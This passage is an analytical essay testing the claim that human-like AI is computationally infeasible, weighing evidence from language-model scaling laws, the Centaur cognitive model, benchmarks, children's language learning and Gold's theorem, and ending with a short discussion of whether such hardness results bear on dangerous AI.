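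A stricter standard is to predict what a writer wrote next. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula to the losses of many models. For a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94, and e^(−1.94) is 0.14. A program that drew each token according to the model's probabilities would therefore match the writer at least 14% of the time. Picking at random from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would match 0.003% of the time. The situations here are texts of up to 2,048 tokens, or roughly 65,000 bits, well beyond the "trivially simple situations" that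 van Rooij and colleagues concede may be solvable.

So by the paper's own definition, the claim that real systems don't meet the bar is wrong for language, one of the capacities the paper extends that claim to.

No experiment can check the theorem's margin, which has to hold for every sufficiently large n. But experiments can count against the prediction, because it was about real systems in situations of real-world size. Jared Kaplan and colleagues also found, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), that models predict tokens late in a text better than tokens near its start, so a longer situation made prediction easier over the lengths they tested.

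The defender would do better to give up the low bar and require a close match with people. Psychology experiments would then be needed to test whether real systems meet that standard.

### Predicting choices in experiments

In the most ambitious attempt so far, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur, a model to predict what people do in psychology experiments. They rewrote 160 experiments as text, with each participant's session as a transcript of instructions, options, choices and outcomes. The collection, Psych-101, records 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. The team then froze the 70 billion weights of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 and trained small added components to predict the choices. These components amounted to 0.15% of the model's weights, and training took about five days on one graphics processor.

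Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. Its loss was 0.44, against 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for cognitive models that psychologists had designed for particular kinds of task. It beat these specialised models in all but one experiment. The researchers also tested task variations missing from the training data, such as a familiar decision task with magic carpets in place of spaceships, and a gambling task with three options. The table converts the losses to probabilities, using e^(−loss) as before.

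| Test | Random guess | Specialised models | Llama | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, all experiments | varies | 57% | 56% | 64% |
| New cover story, two options | 50% | 54% | 53% | 60% |
| Gambling task with three options | 33% | 38% | 54% | 66% |

Each percentage is a lower limit on how often a program would match the person's choice if it drew its own choices from the model's probabilities. In the last two rows Centaur beats random guessing by 10 and 33 percentage points. The theorem would accept a margin of 1/n. According to Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, the median session in Psych-101 is 4,183 tokens long, or about 134,000 bits, so 1/n is less than 0.001%. (The formal bar is lower still, because people press both buttons, so a program that always presses the same one would pass.)

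Binz and colleagues also had Centaur complete some experiments on its own, feeding its choices back to it instead of a real participant's. In a gambling task that measures exploration, it scored 54.12 on average, against 52.78 for people. In a game where the player predicts an opponent's moves, it predicted human opponents with 64% accuracy but an artificial one with only 35%, much like the people in the original study.

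ArnoldIT's blog post *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025) quotes Federico Adolfi, a co-author of the theorem, calling 160 experiments "a grain of sand in the infinite pool of cognition". Oh and Gobet's results give this objection some support. They trained fourteen smaller models on the same data. When the added components were large enough, a model with 0.6 billion weights matched Centaur on new participants, and making models bigger barely helped. But on 18 experiments that were not in the training data, larger models did much better than smaller ones, and only three of the fourteen beat the best model that had no training on human choices. Training therefore seems to help mainly with experiments similar to those in the training data.

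### Shortcuts and self-generated behaviour

Several critics suspect that Centaur predicts choices without using the task. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, report that Centaur still beats the specialised models when the task description is removed and the record of past choices is left in. People's choices have patterns of their own, such as a tendency to repeat the last choice, and a model can use these patterns without information about the task.

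In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) altered the prompts for the four tasks that Centaur predicts best. When they replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time, Centaur kept predicting the real participants' choices instead of answering J, and did so better than the specialised models on all four tasks. When they deleted everything except the choices, it still outperformed those models on two tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues. But it did worse in every altered condition than with the full text, so it must use some of the content.

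Oh and Gobet tested this in more detail across 27 experiments. They kept the format of each transcript but replaced the details of options and outcomes with generic placeholders. This removed 75.7% of what their models had learned and pushed predictions below chance, which can happen because the loss heavily penalises confident mistakes. A model that relied only on past choices would have been unaffected. Shuffling the order of the trials made no difference in a task with independent trials but, as expected, did in one where earlier responses determined later trials.

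The theorem applies even if a program uses shortcuts, since condition (c) allows any method. If a shortcut predicts what people do, a program that uses it matches human behavior better than chance would. Shortcuts do matter for the higher standard, because a model that relies on them is likely to go wrong when the experiment changes.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, raise a more serious problem, which is that predicting a person's next choice is much easier than behaving like a person from start to finish. Suppose someone picks the left-hand option 55 times, notices that it no longer gives rewards, and picks the right-hand one 45 times. Given the person's previous choice each time, the rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the last 99 choices. But a program that used this rule to make its own choices would never switch from the left-hand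 option.

Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur on its own in three tasks. In a task of the kind just described, it adapted only weakly when the better option changed, and some runs never switched, although it had predicted choices better than Llama did. The comparison data for this task came from a standard learning model, not from people. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data, a player has to discover a hidden sorting rule that then changes. Centaur kept applying old rules, and abandoned correct ones, substantially more often than people do.

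The third task was the exploration task on which Binz and colleagues had reported human-like scores. People explore more when they have more turns left, but Namazova and colleagues found no such effect in Centaur. The two groups measured different things, and a program can earn about as much as people do while exploring at the wrong times. Still, a simulated participant that doesn't show the effect an experiment was designed to detect is not much use to the experimenter.

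Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, found some larger discrepancies between Centaur and people in simple tests. ArnoldIT quotes a *Science* report that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven. *Centaur: A model without a theory*, a critique by Bowers and colleagues, attributes such results to the model lacking the basic limits of human cognition.

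These tests support part of van Rooij and colleagues' prediction, because Centaur looks human in some of them and clearly doesn't in others. But they don't show that human-like behaviour is infeasible to learn. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to predict a person's next choice from that person's real history, and the largest discrepancies appeared when other researchers tested it on something else. An engineer could train a system on whole sessions or build in a memory limit, and a seven-digit limit is not a hard pattern to learn.

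Some critics argue that Centaur would explain nothing about the mind even if it were perfect. Olivia Guest told the *New York Times* that "prediction in this context is a red herring" (Zimmer, 2025). *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that a test of outputs alone cannot distinguish a system that thinks from one that does not. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as heading towards a "unified model of behavior sans cognition". These criticisms may be right, but they are hard to reconcile with the Ingenia Theorem, which concerns only outward behaviour. Anyone who learned a unified model of behaviour from data, with or without cognition, would have done what van Rooij and colleagues say is infeasible.

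### How closely ordinary chatbots match people

Centaur had special training on human choices, but *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 ordinary language models, released between April 2024 and April 2026. Its 258 experiments were about common sense, such as who is to blame for an accident or where a ball will land. Many of the questions have no correct answer, so the only standard is what people say. The score for each experiment (R²) is the squared correlation between the models' average answers and people's average answers, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

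The best models scored 0.59 on text, 0.58 on images and 0.43 on video. The researchers also compared one half of the human participants with the other, which gave scores between 0.92 and 0.95. Larger and newer models matched people better, but they improved far more slowly than on tests of mathematics, science and coding, where the same models had come close to full marks.

This is some of the best evidence for a lasting gap between people and models. It comes from a broad collection of experiments supplied by over 30 laboratories that study human thought. But an R² of 0.59 is a correlation of about 0.77, and a system that answered at random would score close to zero. Performance is also improving, although van Rooij and colleagues predicted that it could not scale up.

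The slow improvement has at least one explanation other than intractability. In a later stage of training, developers teach chatbots to be correct and helpful, which often means not answering as a typical person would. Oh and Gobet cite a 2026 finding by Binz and colleagues that this stage makes models less like people, whatever their size or family. CogGym may therefore measure how fast models become more human-like when almost nobody is trying to make them so.

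Researchers who do try report better results. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Chiron on data that include 78 social-science experiments. They report that its errors in estimating effect sizes were 82% to 94% lower than those of the comparison models. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents designed experiments, ran them on participants simulated by Centaur, and proposed theories to explain the results. The researchers then tested the theories on ten experiments with real people and report that such theories can generalise. Outside groups have not had much time to check either result, and Centaur's history suggests that they will find problems.

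Van Rooij and colleagues call for more critical tests of human-likeness, citing an argument by Bowers and colleagues for severe testing. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), a post on the philosophy of statistics blog Error Statistics, discusses that argument. A claim passes a severe test only if the test would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were. For example, a network that recognises pictures as accurately as people do might still do it quite differently, so its accuracy is weak evidence that it sees as people do. But the prediction that rigorous tests will find differences does not provide a severe test either, since any imperfect imitation would confirm it.

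### Human-level performance in 2026

A system can also perform as well as people without behaving as they do, and van Rooij and colleagues apply their theorem to such human-level performance too.

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and the system has to work out the goal and the rules by acting. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the benchmark, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* that people can solve all the environments and that the best score by a leading AI model at the launch in March 2026 was 0.50%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Both scores come from the benchmark's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. With a harness that keeps OpenAI's record of the model's reasoning between requests, Astra scored 99.9% and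 used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5% (QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, September 2026). OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected and slightly smaller set, according to AGI Society. OpenAI has also announced a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and says that a more capable internal model produced it. The proof still awaits independent scrutiny. On October 6 the company published 722 mathematical manuscripts by that model and warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, October 2026).

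A large jump in a score can overstate the change in ability. If a game level needs 50 correct actions in a row, a system that gets each action right 90% of the time passes about 0.5% of such levels, and one that gets each right 99% of the time passes about 60%. Van Rooij and colleagues similarly cite evidence that when abilities seem to emerge suddenly, the cause is often the researchers' choice of metric. Still, cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% is real progress, and it contradicts the idea that scores cannot rise on tasks this complex.

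AGI Society lists lower scores for Astra on other tests, including 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. A low score doesn't always mean that people do better, because few individuals could answer more than a small part of Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many fields. Researchers have also proposed tests that nobody has yet tried directly on Astra.

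Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in response to Astra's release that "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society points out that neither gave a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted. ARC Prize cautions that a perfect score on its benchmark would not by itself prove AGI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field, answered Huang with ten varied tasks he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. The two agreed that completing eight would be strong evidence of generality.

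The dispute matters less than one might expect because the intractability argument uses a much lower standard than AGI. FrontierMath answers are hard to guess, so a system that gets even a few right performs better than chance. However, van Rooij and Guest allow for success on "well-circumscribed tasks", and a set of mathematics problems may qualify. ARC-AGI-3 is harder to dismiss as well-circumscribed because its designers built it to present unfamiliar environments, though they all share one general format.

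### Systems that do more than learn from examples

Astra's results are also a poor test of the theorem, because Dr. Ingenia has only samples of human behaviour to work from, while current systems use more than that. After training a model on text, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and receives a reward when a checker accepts its answer. The finished system may also search through many attempts, run code or look things up.

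More information can turn an infeasible problem into an easy one. Finite automata are hard to learn from random examples under Kearns and Valiant's assumptions, but Dana Angluin proved in 1987 that a fast learner can succeed if it may also submit strings of its own and see how the machine classifies them. The learner can test whether two strings leave the machine in the same state by adding the same endings to both and comparing the answers. A system that tries moves in a game or submits a proof to a checker gets this kind of information. Some functions, such as pseudorandom ones, remain hard to learn even when the learner can choose its own inputs.

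Human-level mathematics wouldn't refute a claim that learning from human examples alone is infeasible. It would show that the claim is a bad basis for forecasts, because engineers have other ways to reach that level. It also wouldn't show that a system is human-like, since a system that solves puzzles in fewer actions than most people, or remembers 256 digits, departs from human behaviour. Likewise, a low score on CogGym is no evidence that a system lacks ability.

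### What finite results can settle

Test scores cannot contradict the Ingenia Theorem, because the distribution on which a method fails need not be the human one. But they can contradict the paper's conclusion that every system built in the next few decades will fail to meet the low bar, because that conclusion is about particular systems at finite sizes.

The optimists' inference has a similar weakness, since a trend over a limited range is weak evidence of what happens beyond it. A method that takes 1.1ⁿ steps is faster than one that takes n³ steps for problem sizes from 2 up to about 160, but far slower at 1,000. Someone who measured only the small sizes would choose the wrong method for large ones.

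In the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, the loss is a constant, 1.69, plus two terms, one that shrinks as a power of the model's size and one that shrinks as a power of the amount of training data. Halving both terms takes about eight times as many weights and twelve times as much data, and so about 90 times as much computation. That is a lot, but the computation grows only as a polynomial in the accuracy gained, which one would not expect if the problem were intractable. The constant is less reassuring, because it includes any pattern that networks of this kind cannot find as well as the true unpredictability of text.

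The formula also holds the length of the texts roughly fixed, whereas intractability is about what happens as situations get longer. The closest measurements come from METR, which tests AI systems on software tasks and records how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later reduced its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

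If each extra hour of task length doubled the computation required, ten times as much computation would add only about three hours. Developers have increased training computation roughly exponentially, so task length would have risen by about the same number of hours each year. Instead it grew about sixtyfold in 29 months, as one would expect if the required computation grew polynomially with task length. However, better algorithms account for part of the growth, nearly all the tasks are software tasks, and METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The systems were also trained with reinforcement learning, and METR scored them on success, not on resemblance to people. Nobody seems to have run the corresponding test for human-likeness, which would measure how fast training computation grows as situations get longer and the required match with people stays the same.

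## Whether human learners show that cognition is learnable

Children acquire human behaviour from a limited amount of experience. A newborn cannot talk, add up prices or guess what a friend is thinking, but most twenty-year-olds can do all three. Many people take this as proof that learning such behaviour is tractable and that any argument to the contrary must be flawed.

Children also seem to learn with a modest amount of computation. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second are more likely than not enough to match what a human brain does, and he considered anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible. At 10¹⁵, twenty years of brain activity comes to about 6 × 10²³ operations. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs of 2025 used several hundred times as many.

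AI-by-Learning counts a behaviour as human-like if a person might display it, so anything a newborn does already meets this standard. A better example of learning is a baby born in Lyon and adopted in Osaka, who grows up speaking Japanese. Genes contain no Japanese vocabulary, so the child must have learned it from the people nearby. The distribution to be learned is then what Japanese speakers say in various situations, and the child learns to imitate it very well.

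### The Ingenia proof with a child in it

Guerzhoy tested the Ingenia proof by replacing human behaviour with photographs. Another test keeps the human behaviour and replaces the engineer's learning method with a child's. Van Rooij and colleagues let Dr. Ingenia use any method, and they grant that cognition is computation. Under these assumptions, a child's brain is a method that takes in samples of what people do and produces a program, small enough to fit in the brain, for behaving similarly.

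The proof then works as before. If children could learn from samples to behave like the adults around them, we could give several hundred children the labelled bit strings from an instance of Perfect-vs-Chance, test each child on new strings, and answer "perfect" if the best child does clearly better than chance. This would solve an NP-hard problem with a feasible amount of work, so by the same contradiction children cannot learn to behave like adults.

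Real children would fail the bit-string test, but that is irrelevant to whether they can learn Japanese. The proof fails where Guerzhoy said it did, at the step from one distribution to all distributions. If the theorem showed that no method can learn the human distribution, it would also apply to children, who do learn it.

A defender can reply that children have a head start, because a newborn's brain already suits what it will have to learn. That is surely true, but the theorem still covers children, since condition (c) allows methods with any built-in preferences. A defender who makes this reply concedes that at least one feasible method learns human behaviour. They can still claim that engineers will never find such a method, but the Ingenia Theorem doesn't cover engineers' search for methods.

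Another possible reply is that children don't only watch, but also ask questions, try out words and see how people react. The theorem therefore doesn't cover children, but, as the previous section explained, it doesn't cover the builders of current systems either, for the same reason.

### Running a mind and finding one

Van Rooij's own view of the mind might seem to conflict with the theorem. Her doctoral thesis, *Tractable Cognition* (2003), discusses what she calls the tractable cognition thesis, which holds that because brains have limited space and time, only tractable functions can describe what they do.

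The theorem is consistent with minds that take little computation to run, because it concerns only the computation needed to find one from data. A 2021 result by Rich and colleagues, which van Rooij and Guest cite, applies the same distinction to scientists who study the mind. According to the outline in Against Professional Philosophy's *intractability in cognitive science further problems for mechanism* (2025), inferring a function or algorithm that explains observed behaviour is NP-hard even when the mind that produced the behaviour is tractable. If there is no limit on the length of the explanation, the problem is uncomputable.

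But van Rooij and colleagues include learning, alongside perception, reasoning and planning, in their list of human capacities that cognitive science has to explain. If every human cognitive capacity is tractable, so is the one that turns a newborn's brain and twenty years of experience into an adult's abilities. Anyone who accepts the tractable cognition thesis must therefore accept the main premise of the argument from children.

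Engineers still face a problem, because the newborn's brain is one of the inputs to that tractable process and nobody knows how to specify it.

### How big the head start is

The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each is one of four possible letters and so holds at most two bits, which limits the whole genome to about 775 megabytes. A language model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at the usual precision, roughly 180 times as much.

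So the genome cannot contain a finished adult mind. The brain has something like 100 trillion connections. Recording even one bit about each would take 16,000 times as much space as the genome has. The genome must instead encode rules for growing a brain that can learn, and most of it is probably not about the brain. (The egg cell and the womb also shape the newborn, so the genome is not quite the whole of the starting point.)

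A small head start can still be essential. Chimpanzees raised in human homes have learned to say a few words at most, although they heard plenty of speech. Their genomes differ from ours at about 35 million single letters, plus some insertions and deletions. A compressed list of the single-letter differences would be about 40 megabytes, and most of those differences probably have no effect. The differences that let a child, but not a chimpanzee, learn Japanese may therefore contain very little information.

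That is only somewhat encouraging for engineers, because a short program can be very hard to find, just as a 128-bit cipher key can be. We can use the program's size to estimate roughly how much data would be enough to identify the right starting point, but not how much computation the search would take.

### Evolution as the search

Evolution has already searched for a newborn's brain, and Rich, Blokpoel, van Rooij and colleagues (2020) argue in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* that this search was very hard. They consider theories in which evolution gave people a mind whose every operation is fast, such as a set of simple rules of thumb or a large number of specialised modules. They formally define evolution's task as finding a mind of the kind the theory permits whose average score reaches some minimum, given a set of situations, the possible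 actions and a score for how good each action is in each situation.

They prove that this is NP-hard for three popular theories of this type. The difficulty might come from the number of possibilities. If a rule of thumb can use only ten of 1,000 available cues, evolution has to select the ten, and there are as many possible selections as in sparse parity with ten relevant bits out of 1,000.

According to a proof by Rich and colleagues, evolution could easily produce a mind that reasons by brute force, checking every combination of actions and situations for the best one, because a short fixed program describes it. But such a mind would take far too long to make a decision, and evolution would have no general way to produce a fast one. They add that randomness would not help evolution, because randomised search is also subject to the limits on feasible computation.

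Rich and colleagues' result has the same limitation as the Ingenia Theorem. It shows that no feasible process can find a suitable mind for every possible environment, but evolution only had to find minds suited to the Earth. Rich and colleagues largely accept this. They write that the world must be somehow "friendly", meaning that it tends to present problems that creatures can solve, although they don't consider this an explanation. They also doubt that evolution made all of cognition fast by design. They find it more plausible that evolution did this only in part and left people able to configure their own strategies. This seems close to the view that children learn with a head start from evolution.

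In *Evolvability* (2009), Leslie Valiant, who devised PAC learning, proposed a theory of what evolution can do that treats it as a restricted kind of learning. Suppose an organism does best if it acts exactly when conditions 2, 5 and 7 all hold. Its offspring's rules each add, drop or swap a condition in its own rule. Each offspring faces a random sample of situations, and those whose rules do better overall survive. A class of target rules is evolvable if this process gets close to any of them with a polynomial number of generations, offspring and situations. Valiant proved that rules like the one in the example are evolvable when the situations are uniformly random.

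Selection in this model depends only on an organism's overall performance, so evolution cannot use the details of individual examples. Valiant showed that anything evolvable can be learned efficiently in Kearns's model, where the learner sees only averages over examples. Parity functions cannot be learned this way, so they are not evolvable.

If Valiant's model of evolution is roughly right, a learner restricted to averages could have found anything that evolution put into the newborn's brain in a polynomial number of trials. Gradient descent is close to being such a learner, so this is mildly encouraging for engineers. But a polynomial number can still be enormous, and evolution's trials were whole lives in a real environment, which provide different information from a collection of text.

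Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on forecasting advanced AI estimates how much computation evolution used. It multiplies the time since the first nervous systems (about 10¹⁶ seconds) by the number of animals alive at once (about 10²¹) and by the computation in a typical animal's nervous system (about 10⁴ operations a second, as in a tiny worm). The result is 10⁴¹ operations, about 200 trillion times as many as the largest training runs of 2025 used.

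Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2012 that re-running the evolution of nervous systems in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second, depending on how much detail the simulation of a neuron needs. *Evolution and the structure of learning agents* (2012) gives a simpler calculation for an agent that starts with 400 million bits of built-in information and learns what it needs in 25 years. A billion agents would take about 170 million years to find those bits by evolutionary search. The 400 million is assumed for the example, so the result mainly illustrates how much faster learning can be once the search is over.

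None of these figures is a good guide to what engineers would need. They could be much too high, because evolution selected for survival and reproduction, mostly in lineages that did not lead to human intelligence, whereas an engineer can select for intelligence directly. They could also be too low, because they cover only what happens inside nervous systems and omit the bodies and surroundings that determined which animals survived.

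Evolution's success in producing human intelligence is weak evidence that a similar search would usually succeed. Shulman and Bostrom point out that we would find ourselves on a planet where intelligence evolved even if it had evolved on only one planet in a trillion. Abilities that evolved several times are better evidence, because our existence did not require them to evolve in other lineages. Octopuses and crows solve problems quite well, and their intelligence evolved largely separately from ours. But language as flexible as ours evolved only once, as far as we know.

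### Gold's theorem and what linguists made of it

Linguists have had an argument of this kind before. In *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), E. Mark Gold studied a learner who hears grammatical sentences one at a time and guesses the language after each. The learner succeeds if the guesses eventually settle on the right language, whatever order the sentences come in. Nobody tells the learner which sentences are ungrammatical.

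Suppose that the possible languages are "strings of at most n a's" for every n, plus a language that contains strings of a's of every length. A speaker who wants to defeat the learner repeats "a" until the learner guesses that it is the only string in the language. The learner has to guess this eventually, because it may be true. The speaker then adds "aa" and repeats both strings until the learner guesses that these are the only two, then adds "aaa", and so on. If at some stage the learner never makes the guess, they fail to learn the finite language they are hearing. If they always make it, they change their mind forever and never settle on the infinite language, which is then the one they are hearing.

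Gold concluded that no learner can succeed on any class of languages that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite one. Most classes of grammar that linguists considered at the time meet this condition. The theorem holds even if the learner has unlimited computing time, so it is about the limits of data, whereas the Ingenia Theorem is about the limits of computation. But the two have the same form, since for every learner there is some language, presented in some order, on which it fails.

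Hardly anyone took Gold's theorem to mean that children cannot learn to talk. Gold suggested that human languages might belong to a much narrower class, that children might receive unnoticed corrections, or that the order in which they hear sentences might help. Linguists then argued about which explanation was right. The Ingenia Theorem could likewise be read as a reason to ask what makes human behaviour learnable.

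Many linguists favoured the view that children know in advance that their language belongs to a narrow class, partly because of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. The general argument, as given in the book review *Cecelia Heyes, Cognitive Gadgets*, is that a learner's evidence is not enough to explain what the learner comes to know, so a general-purpose learning device could not acquire that knowledge in time. Noam Chomsky applied the argument to grammar. To turn "The man who is tall is happy" into a question, children move the second "is" and ask "Is the man who is tall happy?" The rule "move the first 'is'" fits most of the simple questions they hear, but it would produce "Is the man who tall is happy?", which children don't say. Chomsky inferred that they never seriously consider that rule.

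Philosophers and psychologists still disagree about how much of cognition is learned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* describes two extremes. Radical empiricists think that general learning mechanisms build all our concepts and knowledge from perception, while defenders of massive modularity think that the mind consists of many specialised systems. The answer may differ from one ability to another.

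Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi replied to the pessimistic reading of Gold in *"Ideal learning" of natural language* (2007). They dropped his assumptions that the sentences may come in the most unhelpful order and that the learner has to identify the language exactly. Instead, they assumed that a computable process involving chance produces the speech, and that the learner has to predict what comes next. The learner considers every program that could have produced the speech so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. If the speech is written as a string of bits and the shortest program that describes the process is K bits long, the learner's expected squared prediction errors add up to at most about 0.35 × K, however long the learner listens.

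Frank Mollica and Steven Piantadosi estimated in 2019 that an adult English speaker has stored about 12.5 million bits about the language, nearly all of it about words and their meanings. If K were 12.5 million, the squared prediction errors would total at most about 4.3 million. A child of five has heard speech that would take about a billion bits to write down, so most of the predictions would have to be very good. The true K is larger, because what people say also depends on what they know about the world.

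A learner of this kind doesn't need corrections, because not hearing a form is also evidence. Suppose one grammar produces only "went" and another produces "went" and "goed" equally often. Hearing "went" twenty times and never "goed" is about a million times less likely under the second grammar than under the first. Gold's learner could not use this evidence because the speaker in his model may withhold any sentence for as long as they like.

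Chater and Vitányi's ideal learner is uncomputable, however, because it has to consider every possible program, including ones that never finish. They showed that children may get enough data to learn a language, which answers the part of the old argument about data. But they did not show that any fast method can learn from that data, so learning a language could still be computationally infeasible without the right prior knowledge.

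### Learning from as many words as a child hears

*How children learn to talk*, a post on Donders Wonders, the blog of the research institute where van Rooij works, says that children start talking after hearing "just a few million words". Day-long recordings in American homes suggest that young children hear about 12,000 words a day from adults, or 4.4 million a year, so they hear a few million in roughly a year. At that rate, a child has heard about 22 million words by the age of five. The 70-billion-weight model in the previous section was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about a trillion words, nearly 50,000 times as many as the five-year-old has heard.

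Some of this gap arises because the comparison leaves out that children see and touch the things people talk about, and that they talk back. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as many bytes through the eyes as the largest language models of 2024 had read. But children born blind also learn to talk, so vision can't be essential. Caroline Rowland, who led a 2025 study of how children acquire language, concludes in the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* that engineers may have to redesign their systems "from the ground up" for machines to learn language as well as people do.

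The BabyLM Challenge directly tests whether machines can learn from about as much language as a child gets. Teams train a language model on at most 10 million or 100 million words, the larger of which is more than a child hears in the first ten years. The organisers then test the models on grammar, for example by checking which of two similar sentences a model assigns a higher probability, and on other language tasks. Over 30 teams entered the first round in 2023. Alex Warstadt and the other organisers reported that the best entries, which used an improved network design, outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Many teams tried to imitate childhood by training on simple text before harder text, mostly without success.

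The second round, in 2024, added a track with images. None of its entries beat the organisers' baseline models, which is disappointing for anyone who expects vision to make up for the missing text. The organisers also found that entries using more computation tended to perform better, although the amount of text was fixed. The third round, in 2025, added a track in which a model can learn from exchanges with a teacher model. The call for the fourth, in 2026, adds a multilingual track.

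These results weaken the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument as it applies to grammar. A network with no built-in knowledge of English can learn much of English grammar from about as many words as a person might hear while growing up. The results also suggest that computation can partly replace built-in knowledge, as it can replace data in the parity experiments. But the best BabyLM models cannot hold a conversation as a ten-year-old can, and they learn from text already divided into words. Whether more computation would close the rest of the gap is unknown.

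Children show that some learner, with some starting point, can acquire human behaviour from a feasible amount of experience and computation, which refutes the claim that no such learner is possible. Their success doesn't show that gradient descent on text, or any other method engineers now have, will succeed, because nobody knows how much of the child's success comes from the starting point, or how hard it would be to find another starting point that works as well.

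## Whether the hardness results bear on dangerous AI

Some people take the claim that human-like AI is infeasible as a reason not to fear AI. This conflates three claims: that engineers cannot feasibly build AI that behaves as people do, that they cannot build AI that performs as well as people do, and that they cannot build AI that could cause enormous harm. The Ingenia Theorem proves none of them, because the distributions it shows to be hard to learn may have nothing to do with people.

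| Claim | What a repaired theorem would show |
|---|---|
| Human-like AI is infeasible | True of systems that learn only from samples of what people do |
| Human-level AI is infeasible | True of systems that learn only from samples of competent answers |
| Dangerous AI is infeasible | Little, unless a system can become dangerous only by learning from such samples |

Taken literally, the repaired theorem would rule out learning even a narrow skill from examples, because a program only has to beat random picking by a small margin. Suppose questions about computer security make up one situation in a thousand, and a program answers those competently and everything else with gibberish. Random picking almost never produces a competent page of text, so the program beats it by about 0.1 percentage points. A margin of 1/n is only about 0.004 points for page-long situations of 24,000 bits.

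Current chatbots already meet a low standard for language, so a defender of the intractability argument has to set a higher one, perhaps a close match with people in nearly every situation. A system can fail that standard and still be very good at something dangerous.

### Hardness as an argument against doom

Van Rooij and colleagues aim their theorem at the idea that human-level AI is a "short-term inevitability". Other people usually make the further argument that such AI could lead to extinction.

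Dwayne Monroe, a technologist who defends Guest and van Rooij against online attacks, rejects both talk of AGI and talk of extinction. Monroe (2026), in *The AGI Inquisition*, calls AGI "a meta marketing term" and complains that "boosters and doomers (often, the same people)" will not show their work. His post does not mention the theorem. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, describes the extinction thesis as "a speculative hypothesis amplified by a speculative financial bubble". Both are complaints about missing evidence, and neither depends on any proof about learning.

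Others do appeal to complexity theory. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, writes that "AI eschatology rests on intuitions about 'intelligence' that have no technical definition", and proposes computational hardness as a firmer basis for thinking about what AI can do. *The Complexity Cliff*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a superintelligence "can't 'think harder' to solve NP-complete problems".

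Computational hardness limits any AI, and some of the limits are reassuring. If standard ciphers are as strong as cryptographers believe, no AI will break them through intelligence alone. But thieves usually get around encryption by stealing a password or exploiting a software bug, and physicists built nuclear weapons without a fast method for NP-complete problems. The same limits also apply to people trying to prevent a disaster.

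### Ability that does not come from copying people

An AI system could be dangerous without resembling a person, just as a virus can kill millions of people. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) reports an argument by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels that AI systems able to evolve "might pose risks long before" they reached human-level intelligence. An essay in Noema regards extinction by a rogue AI as too hypothetical to dominate public debate, but still mentions "massive death from misuse of (non-superintelligent) AI". Even the more extreme fears do not involve an artificial person. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) describes the feared intelligence as alien to us and extinction as a result of its indifference.

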